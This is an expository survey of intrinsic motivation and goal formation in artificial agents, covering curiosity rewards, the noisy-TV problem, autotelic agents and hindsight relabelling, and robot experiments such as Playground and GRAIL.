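# Intrinsic Motivation and the Formation of Goals in Artificial Agents

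## What intrinsic motivation and goals are

In artificial intelligence and robotics, intrinsic motivation is an internal signal that rewards or directs an agent's learning for its own sake. The signal may track novelty, surprise or growing skill. Engineers give such signals to agents that have no task yet, so that the agents gain knowledge and abilities that may be useful for later tasks. Some of these agents also set their own goals. They choose an outcome, try to bring it about and score their own attempt. Such agents are called autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). The research draws on developmental robotics, in which researchers build robots to model how children learn, and on reinforcement learning, the source of most of the algorithms.

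### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by adjusting the policy to maximise the total reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a Markov decision process with five parts: the states S, the actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution ρ0 over starting states, and a reward function R. The agent maximises the discounted sum r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + …, where the discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, can make distant rewards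 count for less. In the standard problem, the agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but cannot consult R itself, so it cannot work out what reward a different outcome would have brought. Agents that set their own goals learn in a way that depends on being able to consult their reward function.

A robot arm sits within reach of a lever that lights a lamp. If the designer gives the arm one point whenever the lamp is lit, the reward is extrinsic, because someone outside the learning process chose which outcome to reward. If the arm instead gets points whenever its predictions about its surroundings improve, the reward is intrinsic, and the lamp matters only as long as the arm has something left to learn about it.

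Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its own sake rather than for a separate outcome. Roboticists have often taken "intrinsic" to mean "coming from inside", which Oudeyer and Kaplan call a confusion in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008). They illustrate the difference with a child's homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because the grades may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate outcome. Only the child who works because they enjoy the mathematics has an intrinsic motive. Similarly, a reward that a robot arm received for keeping its battery full would be extrinsic, even though it would arise inside the machine.

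Oudeyer and Kaplan suspected that defining intrinsic motivation by "separate outcomes" can become circular, so they looked for a definition that an engineer could apply and found one in the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. On their reading, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what they mean. A reward for surprise qualifies because a program can compute surprise without information about which input comes from a thermometer and which from a camera. A reward for warmth doesn't qualify because computing it requires identifying the input that measures temperature.

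Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations help an animal get material resources or a robot accomplish its user's goals, and their benefits are immediate. Intrinsic motivations help an agent gain knowledge and skills, which are useful later. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, whereas curiosity about a fact tends to vanish for good once the agent has learned it. Because the benefits of intrinsic motivations are delayed, an intrinsic signal is hard to evaluate. One remedy Baldassarre describes is to split the agent's life into two phases, as a robot competition called REAL did with a simulated arm, camera and gripper. The robot first played with objects freely, without external goals or rewards, and then had to recreate particular arrangements of those objects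 chosen by the organisers.

The two definitions can classify the same reward differently. Oudeyer and Kaplan count a reward for familiar, predictable situations as intrinsic, though they grant that it typically won't push an agent to explore. Under Baldassarre's functional definition, it is intrinsic only to the extent that it drives learning. An arm with this reward might well do nothing but watch an unlit lamp. The functional definition is probably more useful for explaining where goals come from, since an idle arm gathers little experience from which to form them.

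### From drives to curious machines

Psychologists developed the idea of intrinsic motivation to explain animal behavior that the dominant theory could not. That theory, associated with Clark Hull, held that animals act to reduce bodily imbalances such as hunger. But Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for long periods with no external reward, as *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) recounts. Harlow's group proposed a "manipulation drive" to explain this, and the term "intrinsic motivation" was first used to describe that drive. Other monkeys learned to perform actions for access to a window from which they could watch other monkeys, and mice learned to perform actions that produced only a click or a movement of the cage floor.

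Robert White was not satisfied with inventing a new drive for each such finding. He argued in 1959 that exploration has different dynamics from hunger because it neither responds to a bodily disturbance nor restores a balance. White proposed that animals and people seek competence, and he used the word "effectance" for the motive to have effects on one's surroundings. Berlyne focused on the properties of stimuli that make people and animals explore, among them novelty, surprisingness, complexity and incongruity. He called these properties "collative" because each depends on comparing one piece of information with another. He also observed that the most rewarding situations lie somewhere between the familiar and the wholly new. These two accounts gave engineers rather different starting points, one based on what an agent perceives and the other on what it can do.

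The first computational version followed Berlyne. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a "world model", a component that predicts how the environment will react. An earlier design by Schmidhuber rewarded the agent wherever its predictions failed. As the model improved, the reward for a situation shrank, and the agent became "bored" and moved on. This design fails on the noise screen because no amount of learning makes the next frame predictable, so the error never falls and the agent never gets bored. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the predictions, an early form of what later work calls learning progress. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The curious agent's prediction error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than that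 of an agent exploring at random, because it soon concentrated on the states where it could still learn something. The test was small and random exploration is a weak baseline, but the field still faces the problem it addressed.

By the mid-2000s researchers had produced a crowd of such signals with no common scheme. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, argued that the psychological accounts were not precise enough to implement and sometimes inconsistent, and offered a formal typology in their place. Its main division, which their 2008 paper spells out, has become standard:

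- **Knowledge-based motivation** compares what the agent observes with what it predicted or has seen before. It needs no represented goal.
- **Competence-based motivation** compares a goal that the agent has set with what the agent then achieves. It rewards the agent for how well it does, or for how much better it is getting.

(They added a minor class, morphological motivation, which rewards patterns among the sensors at a single moment, such as sight and sound changing together.)

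The difference shows in behaviour because predicting a thing and controlling it are separate abilities. The arm may predict exactly where the ball will roll after each push and still be unable to put it on a chosen spot. It may also learn by trial and error to switch on the lamp without predicting anything. Oudeyer and Kaplan note that an agent can pursue its own goals without a predictive model.

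However, these labels do not exactly match the psychology. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) examine self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of competence as a basic human need. Building on an earlier analysis of the theory's texts, they distinguish four meanings of "competence" in it: causing effects, using a skill, performing well at an intended task, and growing in ability. They match each meaning to existing algorithms. For the first, White's effectance, they choose RIDE, which rewards an agent for how much it changes what it observes, with a smaller reward for states it has already visited often. RIDE involves no goal, and Colas and colleagues classify it as knowledge-based motivation. An agent can therefore have a motive that White would have recognised as competence without meeting the engineering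 definition.

### What counts as a goal

Colas and colleagues adopt the definition of the psychologists Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, who describe a goal as a "cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. A robot arm that jerks back whenever something touches it has no goal, because it reacts without representing anything. A representation of where a ball is now is not a goal, because the object must be in the future. If the arm can imagine the ball in the far corner, this representation is a goal only once it governs what the arm does.

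To make this usable by a program, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The goal embedding, z_g, is a compact description of the outcome, and the goal-achievement function, R_g, measures the agent's progress towards it. For the goal "lamp on", z_g can be a single digit, and R_g can return 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. For "ball in the far corner", z_g is a pair of coordinates, and R_g can return the negative of the ball's distance from them, so that the score rises as the ball approaches. R_g can instead return 1 when the ball is within a small distance of the target and 0 otherwise. The description can also be an image or a sentence. In each case, a goal constrains one or more states of the world. The constraint can be as tight as a single point or as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one".

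Neither member specifies a goal alone. The coordinates are only two numbers until R_g determines whether they refer to the ball or to the arm's gripper. Later work keeps this structure. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), for example, also describes a goal-embedding function and a goal-achievement function.

The formal definition includes less than the psychological one. Lintunen and colleagues treat a goal simply as a reward-function parameter that indicates which function the agent is currently trying to maximise. In some systems that parameter is only an index, so the agent pursues goal 7 and then goal 12. The index "7" probably doesn't represent a future object in Elliot and Fryer's sense, at least until training ties it to an outcome. The formal definition also leaves out commitment. Nothing in the pair (z_g, R_g) makes an agent act on the goal, so commitment has to come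 from how the rest of the program uses the pair.

Rewards, tasks and skills are related to goals but distinct from them. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at a given step, and the goal-achievement function produces these numbers for as long as the agent pursues that goal. Colas and colleagues use *task* to mean an entire Markov decision process. If someone loosens the lever, the transition function changes, so the arm faces a new task even though "lamp on" is the same goal. A *skill* is a goal together with a policy for reaching it, so the arm can have the goal "lamp on" long before it has the skill.

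An autotelic agent may compute rewards at two levels, which are easily confused. While the arm is pushing the ball, R_g scores its progress towards the corner. A separate signal can score the choice of that goal, for instance by measuring whether the arm is getting better at it with practice. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe the two levels as decisions on different time scales, a slow one about what to attempt and a fast one about how to move.

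### The four steps of goal formation

Goal formation is the process by which an agent comes to have a goal. It has four steps, and a designer can fix any of them in advance.

| Step | What happens | What a designer may fix by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Representing | The agent encodes outcomes and has a way to measure each one | The format of z_g (coordinates, images, words) and the formula for R_g |
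| Generating | Candidate goals come into existence and make up the goal space | A list of goals, or the limits of the region from which they may come |
| Selecting | The agent picks one goal from the goal space | The selection rule, for example an even-handed random draw |
| Committing | The chosen goal governs the agent's actions for a time | The length of an attempt, and whether the agent may give up early |

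Colas and colleagues use a slightly different division. They list four things that an agent might learn in addition to a policy: the goal embeddings, the extent of the goal space, the distribution from which it samples goals, and the goal-achievement functions. The list does not include commitment, which is instead part of the psychological definition and of the training loop, where the program draws a goal once and holds it fixed for the whole attempt.

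Colas and colleagues call an agent "autotelic" if it selects its own goals, even if the designer supplied the embeddings, the goal space and the achievement functions. By this definition, an arm that rolls a die to choose among "lamp on", "ball left" and "ball right" is autotelic, although a person wrote all three goals. The label can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, a game-playing system, adjusts how it mixes intrinsic and extrinsic rewards at the start of each episode. Its developers did not describe this in terms of goals, but Colas and colleagues point out that one may read the mixing parameter as a goal embedding and count the mechanism that sets it as part of the agent. Agent57 then becomes autotelic with no change to its code. Readers can therefore learn little from the label alone about how much of a goal the agent made. To find out, they have to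 check whether the designer or the agent settled each step in forming the goal.

### The autotelic loop

Most of these agents train with some version of a loop that Colas and colleagues describe in general form. The agent starts with an empty memory, an untrained goal-conditioned policy (a rule that picks actions based on the current situation and goal), a goal space and a rule for selecting goals. It then repeats the following steps.

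1. **Sample a goal.** The agent observes the starting state, and its selection rule draws a goal embedding. Suppose the draw is "ball in the left corner".
2. **Act.** The policy takes in the state and the goal at every step and moves the arm. Early in training it moves badly, and the ball ends up at the right edge of the table.
3. **Store the experience.** The memory keeps each transition: the state, the action and the next state. It does not need to keep a reward, because the agent can compute one afterwards for any goal it likes.
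4. **Relabel in hindsight.** The agent takes a batch of old transitions and pairs them with goals other than the one it was pursuing. The push that failed to reach the left corner is a perfectly good example of how to send the ball to the right edge.
5. **Compute the internal reward.** The goal-achievement function scores each transition against its new label, and the failed push now counts as a success.
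6. **Update the policy.** Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to fit the relabelled and rescored batch.
7. **Update the goals.** The agent may revise its goal space, its goal-achievement functions and its selection rule, and it then returns to the first step.

The fourth step, hindsight relabelling, makes the loop much more practical. An untrained arm with a sparse reward would almost never put the ball at its goal and get a signal to learn from. With relabelling, it learns how to reach some goal from nearly every attempt. The idea goes back to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work, and a group led by Marcin Andrychowicz brought it into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Colas and colleagues say it dramatically increases how much agents learn from each interaction. It works best with a single policy that covers all goals, an approach Tom Schaul's group introduced in 2015, because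 what such a policy learns about reaching the right edge also applies to places nearby.

Relabelling can also count chance events as successes. If the goal space includes images of the noise screen, whatever pattern appeared becomes, in hindsight, a goal that the arm has "achieved". The achievement function returns a success, but the policy has learned nothing, because the pattern was just as likely whatever the arm did. The loop has no built-in protection against this, so something else has to keep such goals out of the goal space or keep the arm from practising them.

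An agent's goals often arise from intrinsic motivation. One question is how a signal such as surprise or improving skill leads an agent to represent "lamp on" as an outcome, choose it over a flickering screen and work to achieve it. Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, called the autonomous generation of goals a central open issue, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* still describes building autotelic agents as a major open challenge.

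The other question is whether forming goals can be separated from the motivation behind it. Motivation without goals seems easy to achieve, since Schmidhuber's agent was curious but represented no goals. Whether goals can form without motivation is harder to judge. The arm that rolls a die chooses its goals without curiosity or a sense of progress, but it still rewards itself for reaching them, which Colas and colleagues already count as competence-based motivation. Whether an agent could take up a goal with no motivation of any kind depends on what committing to a goal requires.

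## Curiosity rewards that need no goal

The four main knowledge-based signals are novelty, prediction error, information gain and progress in prediction. They lead to quite different behaviour, as the robot arm illustrates. Suppose that pulling the lever always lights the lamp, and that a screen beside the lamp has pixels that turn black or white at random. The arm has a predictor that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the lamp (1 means lit) and for each pixel (1 means white). Before learning, every output is 0.5.

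### Novelty and prediction error

A novelty reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state. A common form is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The arm would receive 1 the first time it saw the lamp lit, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth, so it would tend to seek the states it had seen least. Counting works when there are few states. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that counts reliably kept agents away from random television screens in small grid worlds, but that counting is not feasible when there are very many unique states. A screen of only 100 black-and-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so nearly every frame is new and gets the full reward. Pseudo-counts extend the idea to large spaces by using a statistical model to estimate how familiar a state is.

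A count is also a rather crude measure of knowledge. Baldassarre points out that it records how often a state has occurred, whether or not the agent has memorised it. A count-based reward for the lamp would fall at the same rate for an arm with a broken predictor as for an arm that had learned how the lever works.

Prediction error measures knowledge more directly. The arm predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the squared difference between prediction and observation. The first pull of the lever gives a reward of (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. After enough pulls, the prediction reaches 1 and the reward falls to 0. A random pixel also gives 0.25 at the start, but its average reward never falls below that. If the arm predicts p, the average squared error is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)², which is still 0.25 at the best prediction, p = 0.5. An arm that seeks prediction error therefore ends up watching the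 screen indefinitely.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to keep the error signal but avoid this trap. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about the leaves even though they don't affect it. They argue that the agent should predict only what it controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

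Their system uses two models. The inverse model compares the images before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. In learning to do this, it also learns to encode each image s as a short list of numbers, φ(s). The leaves don't help with the guess, so training does nothing to make the encoding include them. The forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action a_t and predicts the next encoding, φ̂(s_{t+1}). The agent's reward is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

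r_t = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the only outside reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never found it, but the curious agent learned to find it every time. It still found the vest every time when the experimenters replaced 40% of its view with white noise. A version that predicted raw pixels solved the clean maze but struggled with the noisy one. From a start 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since the experimenters ran each algorithm three times.

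They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies on the way. Surviving earned no reward directly, but an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops surprising it and so yields little curiosity reward.

### The noise problem

The inverse model filters out noise that the agent cannot influence. The filter stops working if the arm can press a button that changes the picture on the screen. The inverse model can detect a button press only by encoding the picture, and the forward model then fails to predict the next picture.

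Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built this situation in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had first trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest this is because game designers reward players for reaching new things, so curiosity often leads to higher scores. None of the games showed the attraction to noise, so the researchers designed an environment to test for it.

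Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms, starting them in the room farthest from a goal worth one point. Agents that received only this point never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both for agents with inverse-model features and for agents whose features came from an untrained random network. After long enough training, some of them reached the goal consistently.

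Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened next. When transitions are random, even a perfect model has an average surprisal equal to the entropy of the transition, so the theory predicts that the agent will seek out the most random transitions it can find. A pixel that is equally likely to be black or white, for example, has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a two-valued pixel.

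The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It measured how soon the agents collected the goal reward, which shows that the television harmed their performance but not how long they spent in front of it. The researchers also had to build the trap themselves. A physical robot would probably meet such traps without anyone building them, because an event can be unpredictable to a particular learner without being random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical property of the wall and of its own body.

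Prediction error is still in use. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes error in a feature space as an extensively explored approach, and it takes the results of Burda and colleagues to show that inverse-model features are the best current option. Their margin over random features was small, though. They did better in 55% of the Atari games, and the main case for them was that they transferred better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

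### Information gain and progress in prediction

Information gain rewards the agent according to how much an observation changes its beliefs. Let P(m) be the probability that the agent gives to a model m of its surroundings before an observation, and P′(m) the probability afterwards. The gain is the sum over all models of P′(m) · log₂(P′(m)/P(m)). Suppose the arm gives equal odds to "the lever lights the lamp" and "the lever does nothing". One pull shows which is true, for a gain of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and a second pull gains nothing. Once the arm is sure that the screen's pixels behave like fair coins, new frames don't change its beliefs, so the gain from watching the screen is also zero.

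This signal is attractive in principle, but an agent whose model is a large neural network can't list every possible model and its probability, so practical versions approximate it. An agent using one of these, VIME, found the vest 46.1% of the time on average in the 270-step *Doom* maze, against 100% for the inverse-model agent of Pathak and colleagues. Pathak's group took the VIME figure from another group's paper, and the two agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is weak evidence about which signal is better.

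Schmidhuber's remedy is to reward the arm for progress in prediction, meaning each drop in its prediction error. As the error for the lamp falls from 0.25 to 0, these drops add up to 0.25. After that, the lever gives no more reward and the arm stops using it. The error for the pixel is still 0.25 on the millionth frame, so the screen never gives any reward.

Measuring progress is harder than it sounds. Oudeyer and colleagues noticed a flaw in systems that compare the latest errors with those from a moment before, whatever the robot was doing at the time. If the arm turns from the screen to a lamp it has already mastered, its error drops from 0.25 to 0 and it earns 0.25 for learning nothing. Such a robot would be drawn to the switch between activities and neglect the activities themselves. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares like with like:

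1. The robot stores each experience as a point that combines what it sensed, what it did and what followed.
2. When a region of this space holds more than a set number of points, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as uniform as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The program averages roughly the last 25 errors and subtracts that average from the same average 15 trials earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress.
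4. The robot considers several possible actions, finds the region each belongs to and usually takes the one with the most recent progress. It picks some actions at random, which also brings in data from regions it would otherwise neglect.

One experiment tested this method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that controlled a toy by sound. One band of frequencies made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. A second band stopped the toy, so its distance depended on the robot's own wheel speeds. A third made the toy move at random. The robot explored the easy band first, then moved on to the harder one, and mostly avoided the random one. Over 100 repetitions, it mastered the harder band about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. A version that sought the largest prediction errors did worse because it spent its time where there was nothing useful to learn.

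Ten years later, Pathak and colleagues still wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Their agents learned from images, which are far harder to divide into regions than the readings of a few sensors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the problem at that scale with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, tested on noisy images of digits and noisy Atari games. It compares the method with four other rewards. Applied to a single random pixel with value x and prediction p, after long training, the five formulas give the following:

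| Method | Reward | Payment for the random pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | (x − p)² | 0.25 |
| Error minus estimated noise | (x − p)² − λ·σ², where σ² is the predicted variance | 0, if λ is 1 and the estimate is right |
| Disagreement among several predictors | Variance of their predictions | 0, once they all predict 0.5 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | (f(x) − f̂(x))² | 0, because the same pixel always gives the same output |
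| Learning Progress Monitoring | Expected error of the previous model minus error of the current one | 0 |

The fourth method is less safe on a whole screen, where most frames are new and the network's output for them is still unfamiliar. The last method uses an expected error as one of the two terms in its subtraction. This should help with another weakness that Oudeyer and colleagues identified in Schmidhuber's original formula. That formula compared the error just before and just after a single experience, so a chance fluctuation could count as progress.

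### The Playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues also ran their system on a physical robot, and the result is still a good example of behaviour that becomes organised without goals. They put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch and bite, but it couldn't walk. Five adjustable numbers controlled these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. Everything came to rest between actions, and a run took nearly a day.

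In the run they describe in detail, the robot first acted at random and then only looked around for a while. Next it bit in all directions, and later it bashed in all directions. It then spent some time looking at the area around one object, before concentrating on biting the toy it could bite and finally on bashing the other toy. The order roughly follows the number of settings each action has, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

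To see how regular this was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the set-up on them and ran the system 200 times inside that model. The full sequence, from looking, to aimless biting and bashing, to well-aimed biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of runs. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and one of repeated successful bashing in 78%.

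The robot chose actions from regions where its predictions were improving, and nothing in its program corresponds to wanting to bite the toy. The experimenters applied the category "successful bite" to the recordings. They had also chosen a small set of movements and sensors that left little of interest to discover except biting and bashing, so the reward signal explains the order in which behaviours appeared better than it explains which ones appeared.

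### What curiosity leaves out

Curiosity rewards supply neither the description of an outcome, z_g, nor the goal-achievement function, R_g. The arm that explores the lever never represents "lamp on" as a goal. Its reward for the lit lamp depends on the state of its predictor, so the reward is 0.25 on one day and 0 on another, whereas R_g for "lamp on" returns 1 every time. No observation counts as success or failure, so the arm never achieves a goal after which it could stop.

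The forward model represents outcomes in advance, since it predicts the result of each action, but these predictions don't serve as goals because the agent isn't committed to making them come true. An error-seeking agent gets the most reward when they are wrong. The broader claim that all these agents have one standing goal, to maximise their reward, depends on the disputed view that all reward maximisation is the pursuit of a goal.

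The lack of a fixed target also shows when learning stalls. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent by curiosity on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then put it on the third. It covered a mean distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after further training on curiosity alone. The agent had reached a point it could not get past, and everything before that point had become predictable. With almost no reward left, its policy slowly degenerated. Unlike the curiosity reward, a goal beyond that point would have stayed in place while the agent failed. It might not have prevented the decline, though, since a yes-or-no achievement function also returns only zeros until the first success.

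### Specific curiosity

Some curiosity looks much more like the pursuit of a goal. Someone who can't place an actor's face looks up the cast, finds the name and stops. Psychologists call this specific curiosity, and contrast it with "diversive" exploration, which relieves boredom. George Loewenstein described it as "the desire for a particular piece of information". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual machine versions miss much of what makes specific curiosity useful. The paper lists five properties of this curiosity: it is directed at something the learner doesn't know, it ends when satisfied, learners voluntarily expose themselves to it, it is transient, and it leads to coherent long-term learning.

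In specific curiosity, the moment that induces curiosity is separate from the moment that satisfies it. If someone presses a hidden pedal and the lamp lights up while the lever is at rest, an arm rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for the surprise but not for finding the explanation. An arm with specific curiosity would try to find out what lit the lamp.

Ady and colleagues explain how an agent can aim at something it doesn't know by drawing on the philosopher Ilhan Inan, who calls the idea of a known unknown an "inostensible concept". The learner builds this concept from ideas it already has, in this case the lamp, its being lit and a cause. It needs to understand what the question is about, but not to know the answer.

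On this account, specific curiosity fits the definition of a goal fairly well. The question can serve as z_g, and R_g can return 1 once the arm has an answer. The "future object" is then a state of the arm's own knowledge instead of a state of the table, which the psychological definition allows. Some theories of curiosity also include the commitment, such as Reinhard Pekrun's, which requires an urge to close the gap in one's knowledge. Each instance of specific curiosity concerns one unknown, much as an autotelic agent holds one goal for the length of an attempt.

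The achievement function is the weak point, because the arm has to recognise an answer it has never seen. The question narrows the search, since whatever lit the lamp should light it again, but a coincidence may also pass this check. If one does, R_g returns 1 and the arm stops searching with a false belief. The goal "lamp on" doesn't have this risk as long as the light sensor works.

Another way to test the claim is to place a new ball in front of the arm while it is making no progress with the lamp, choosing a ball whose movements it can quickly learn to predict. A progress-seeking arm will turn to the ball and leave the question unanswered. If the question is a goal, the arm should keep searching for the answer at least until the attempt ends. It should stop when it finds the pedal, even if its predictions about the pedal could still improve. The Mario agent's decline suggests that an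 ordinary curiosity reward would not keep the arm searching once the ball appeared.

Ady and colleagues built a proof of concept that partly passes this test. In a simple grid world, some locations induced curiosity about a target elsewhere. Their agent went after the target and, over time, also learned to seek out the locations that made it curious. This shows that a designer can make specific curiosity work as a goal, but it is little evidence that a surprise can lead an agent to form its own question, because the researchers built the curiosity-inducing locations into the grid world.

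Specific curiosity therefore belongs with goals, because it requires the agent to represent a question, while the four reward signals do not. It also suggests one way curiosity could produce a goal. A surprise raises a question, and finding the answer becomes the goal. But goals formed this way are only to find something out, so once the arm has discovered the pedal, its curiosity gives it no reason to light the lamp again.

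## How experience becomes a set of goals

To have a goal, a curious robot arm still needs an outcome description, z_g, and a goal-achievement function, R_g. Researchers have built agents that derive both from their own experience in three main ways. The agent can store an event and try to make it happen again. It can learn a compact model of everything it has observed and draw goals from that model. Or it can practise a set of skills, which begin as mere numbers, until each leads to a different outcome. In some of these designs, motivation creates the goal, while in others it only determines how long the agent pursues one.

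### Events that become goals

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes an agent in a simulated playroom. The room contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one that turns music on and one that turns it off. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker it can place on objects. When its eye and hand are both on the switch, it can flick the switch, and when both are on the ball, it can kick the ball towards the marker. The bell rings if the ball hits it. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing.

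The agent starts without any skills, but its designers built in a notion of a "salient event", which covers changes in light and sound. These events can become goals. The agent's skills are options, which in reinforcement learning are a kind of subroutine with three parts: a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start the option, and a condition that ends it.

1. The agent acts at random until a salient event occurs. Suppose the light comes on.
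2. If the agent has no option for this event, it creates one. The option ends when the light comes on, and the state just before the event becomes the first state in which the agent may start it.
3. The agent also creates a model of the option, which learns to predict where the option will lead from each state.
4. The agent receives an intrinsic reward of τ·(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model gave to this outcome and τ is a constant. If τ is 1, a completely unexpected light earns 1, and a light predicted with probability 0.9 earns 0.1.
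5. The reward raises the value of whatever the agent did just before the event, so the agent tries to repeat it. With each repetition both the option and its model improve.
6. As P rises, the reward shrinks. The agent gets "bored" and moves on, but it keeps the option and can use it as a single action within later, more complex options.

The event serves as z_g, and the condition that ends the option serves as R_g. Once started, an option directs behaviour until its event occurs, which gives the agent a simple form of commitment.

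The program creates an option the first time a salient event occurs, so the built-in list of salient events determines what can become a goal. A robot arm with this program would form a goal for the lamp but none for a ball that rolled silently into the corner. Surprise only determines how long the agent keeps returning to that goal. The intrinsic reward affects what the agent chooses to do next, but it doesn't train the options. Each option learns from a separate value attached to reaching its own event, plus any extrinsic reward.

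The agent learned an option for every kind of event in the room, roughly in order of difficulty. It turned the light on and off many times before it moved on. Making the monkey cry out takes 14 steps, including turning on the light to find the blue block, pressing the block to start the music and turning the light off again. The agent learned this quickly once it had the simpler options. Singh and colleagues inspected the policies for the harder events and found that they used the simpler options. In a second experiment, the monkey's cry also earned an extrinsic reward. Over 100 repetitions, agents that also had the intrinsic reward learned the task far faster than agents with the extrinsic reward alone.

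The playroom suits the method because its designers chose objects that make light and sound and arranged them so that easy skills were steps towards hard ones. Even so, the learning curves extend to about 25 million actions. The reward is also open to the noise problem, since a light that came on at random would keep producing reward indefinitely.

A more general design detects visual change of any kind. In *GRAIL*, Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016) presented an architecture that discovers changes in its surroundings, represents them as goals, selects among them and rewards itself when it brings one about. They tested it on reaching tasks in four scenarios with a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. A later version, C-GRAIL, discovers goals in the same way, and *Autonomous learning of multiple, context-dependent tasks* (Santucci, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes the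 mechanism in detail. At each step the program compares the new camera image with the last one. If something other than the robot's arms has changed, it subtracts one image from the other and checks the difference against those already stored. If the difference is new, the program stores it and assigns it to the first free unit of the goal selector, which starts out blank. When the robot later pursues this goal, a matching function compares each new change with the stored image and returns 1 if they overlap and 0 if they don't.

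One event therefore supplies both z_g, the stored image, and R_g, the matching function. In the C-GRAIL experiment, each of three spheres turned green when the robot touched it. The robot obtained the goal "left sphere touched" by touching that sphere once, so nobody had to write a formula for it.

However, the detector doesn't check whether the robot caused the change. A lamp on a timer would enter the map of goals as easily as a lamp the robot lit, and the noise screen could fill the map with useless patterns. Motivation affects the choice between goals only after they have entered the map. The signals from the matching function train a predictor of success, and the robot favours goals for which this prediction is improving. It would probably spend little time on the timed lamp, because its efforts would make no lasting difference, but the useless goals would still take up places in the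 map. *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations and Solving Extrinsic Tasks* (Baldassarre, Lord and colleagues, 2019) describes the same distinction more generally: surprise or novelty can generate goals, and the rate at which the agent achieves them can measure its competence.

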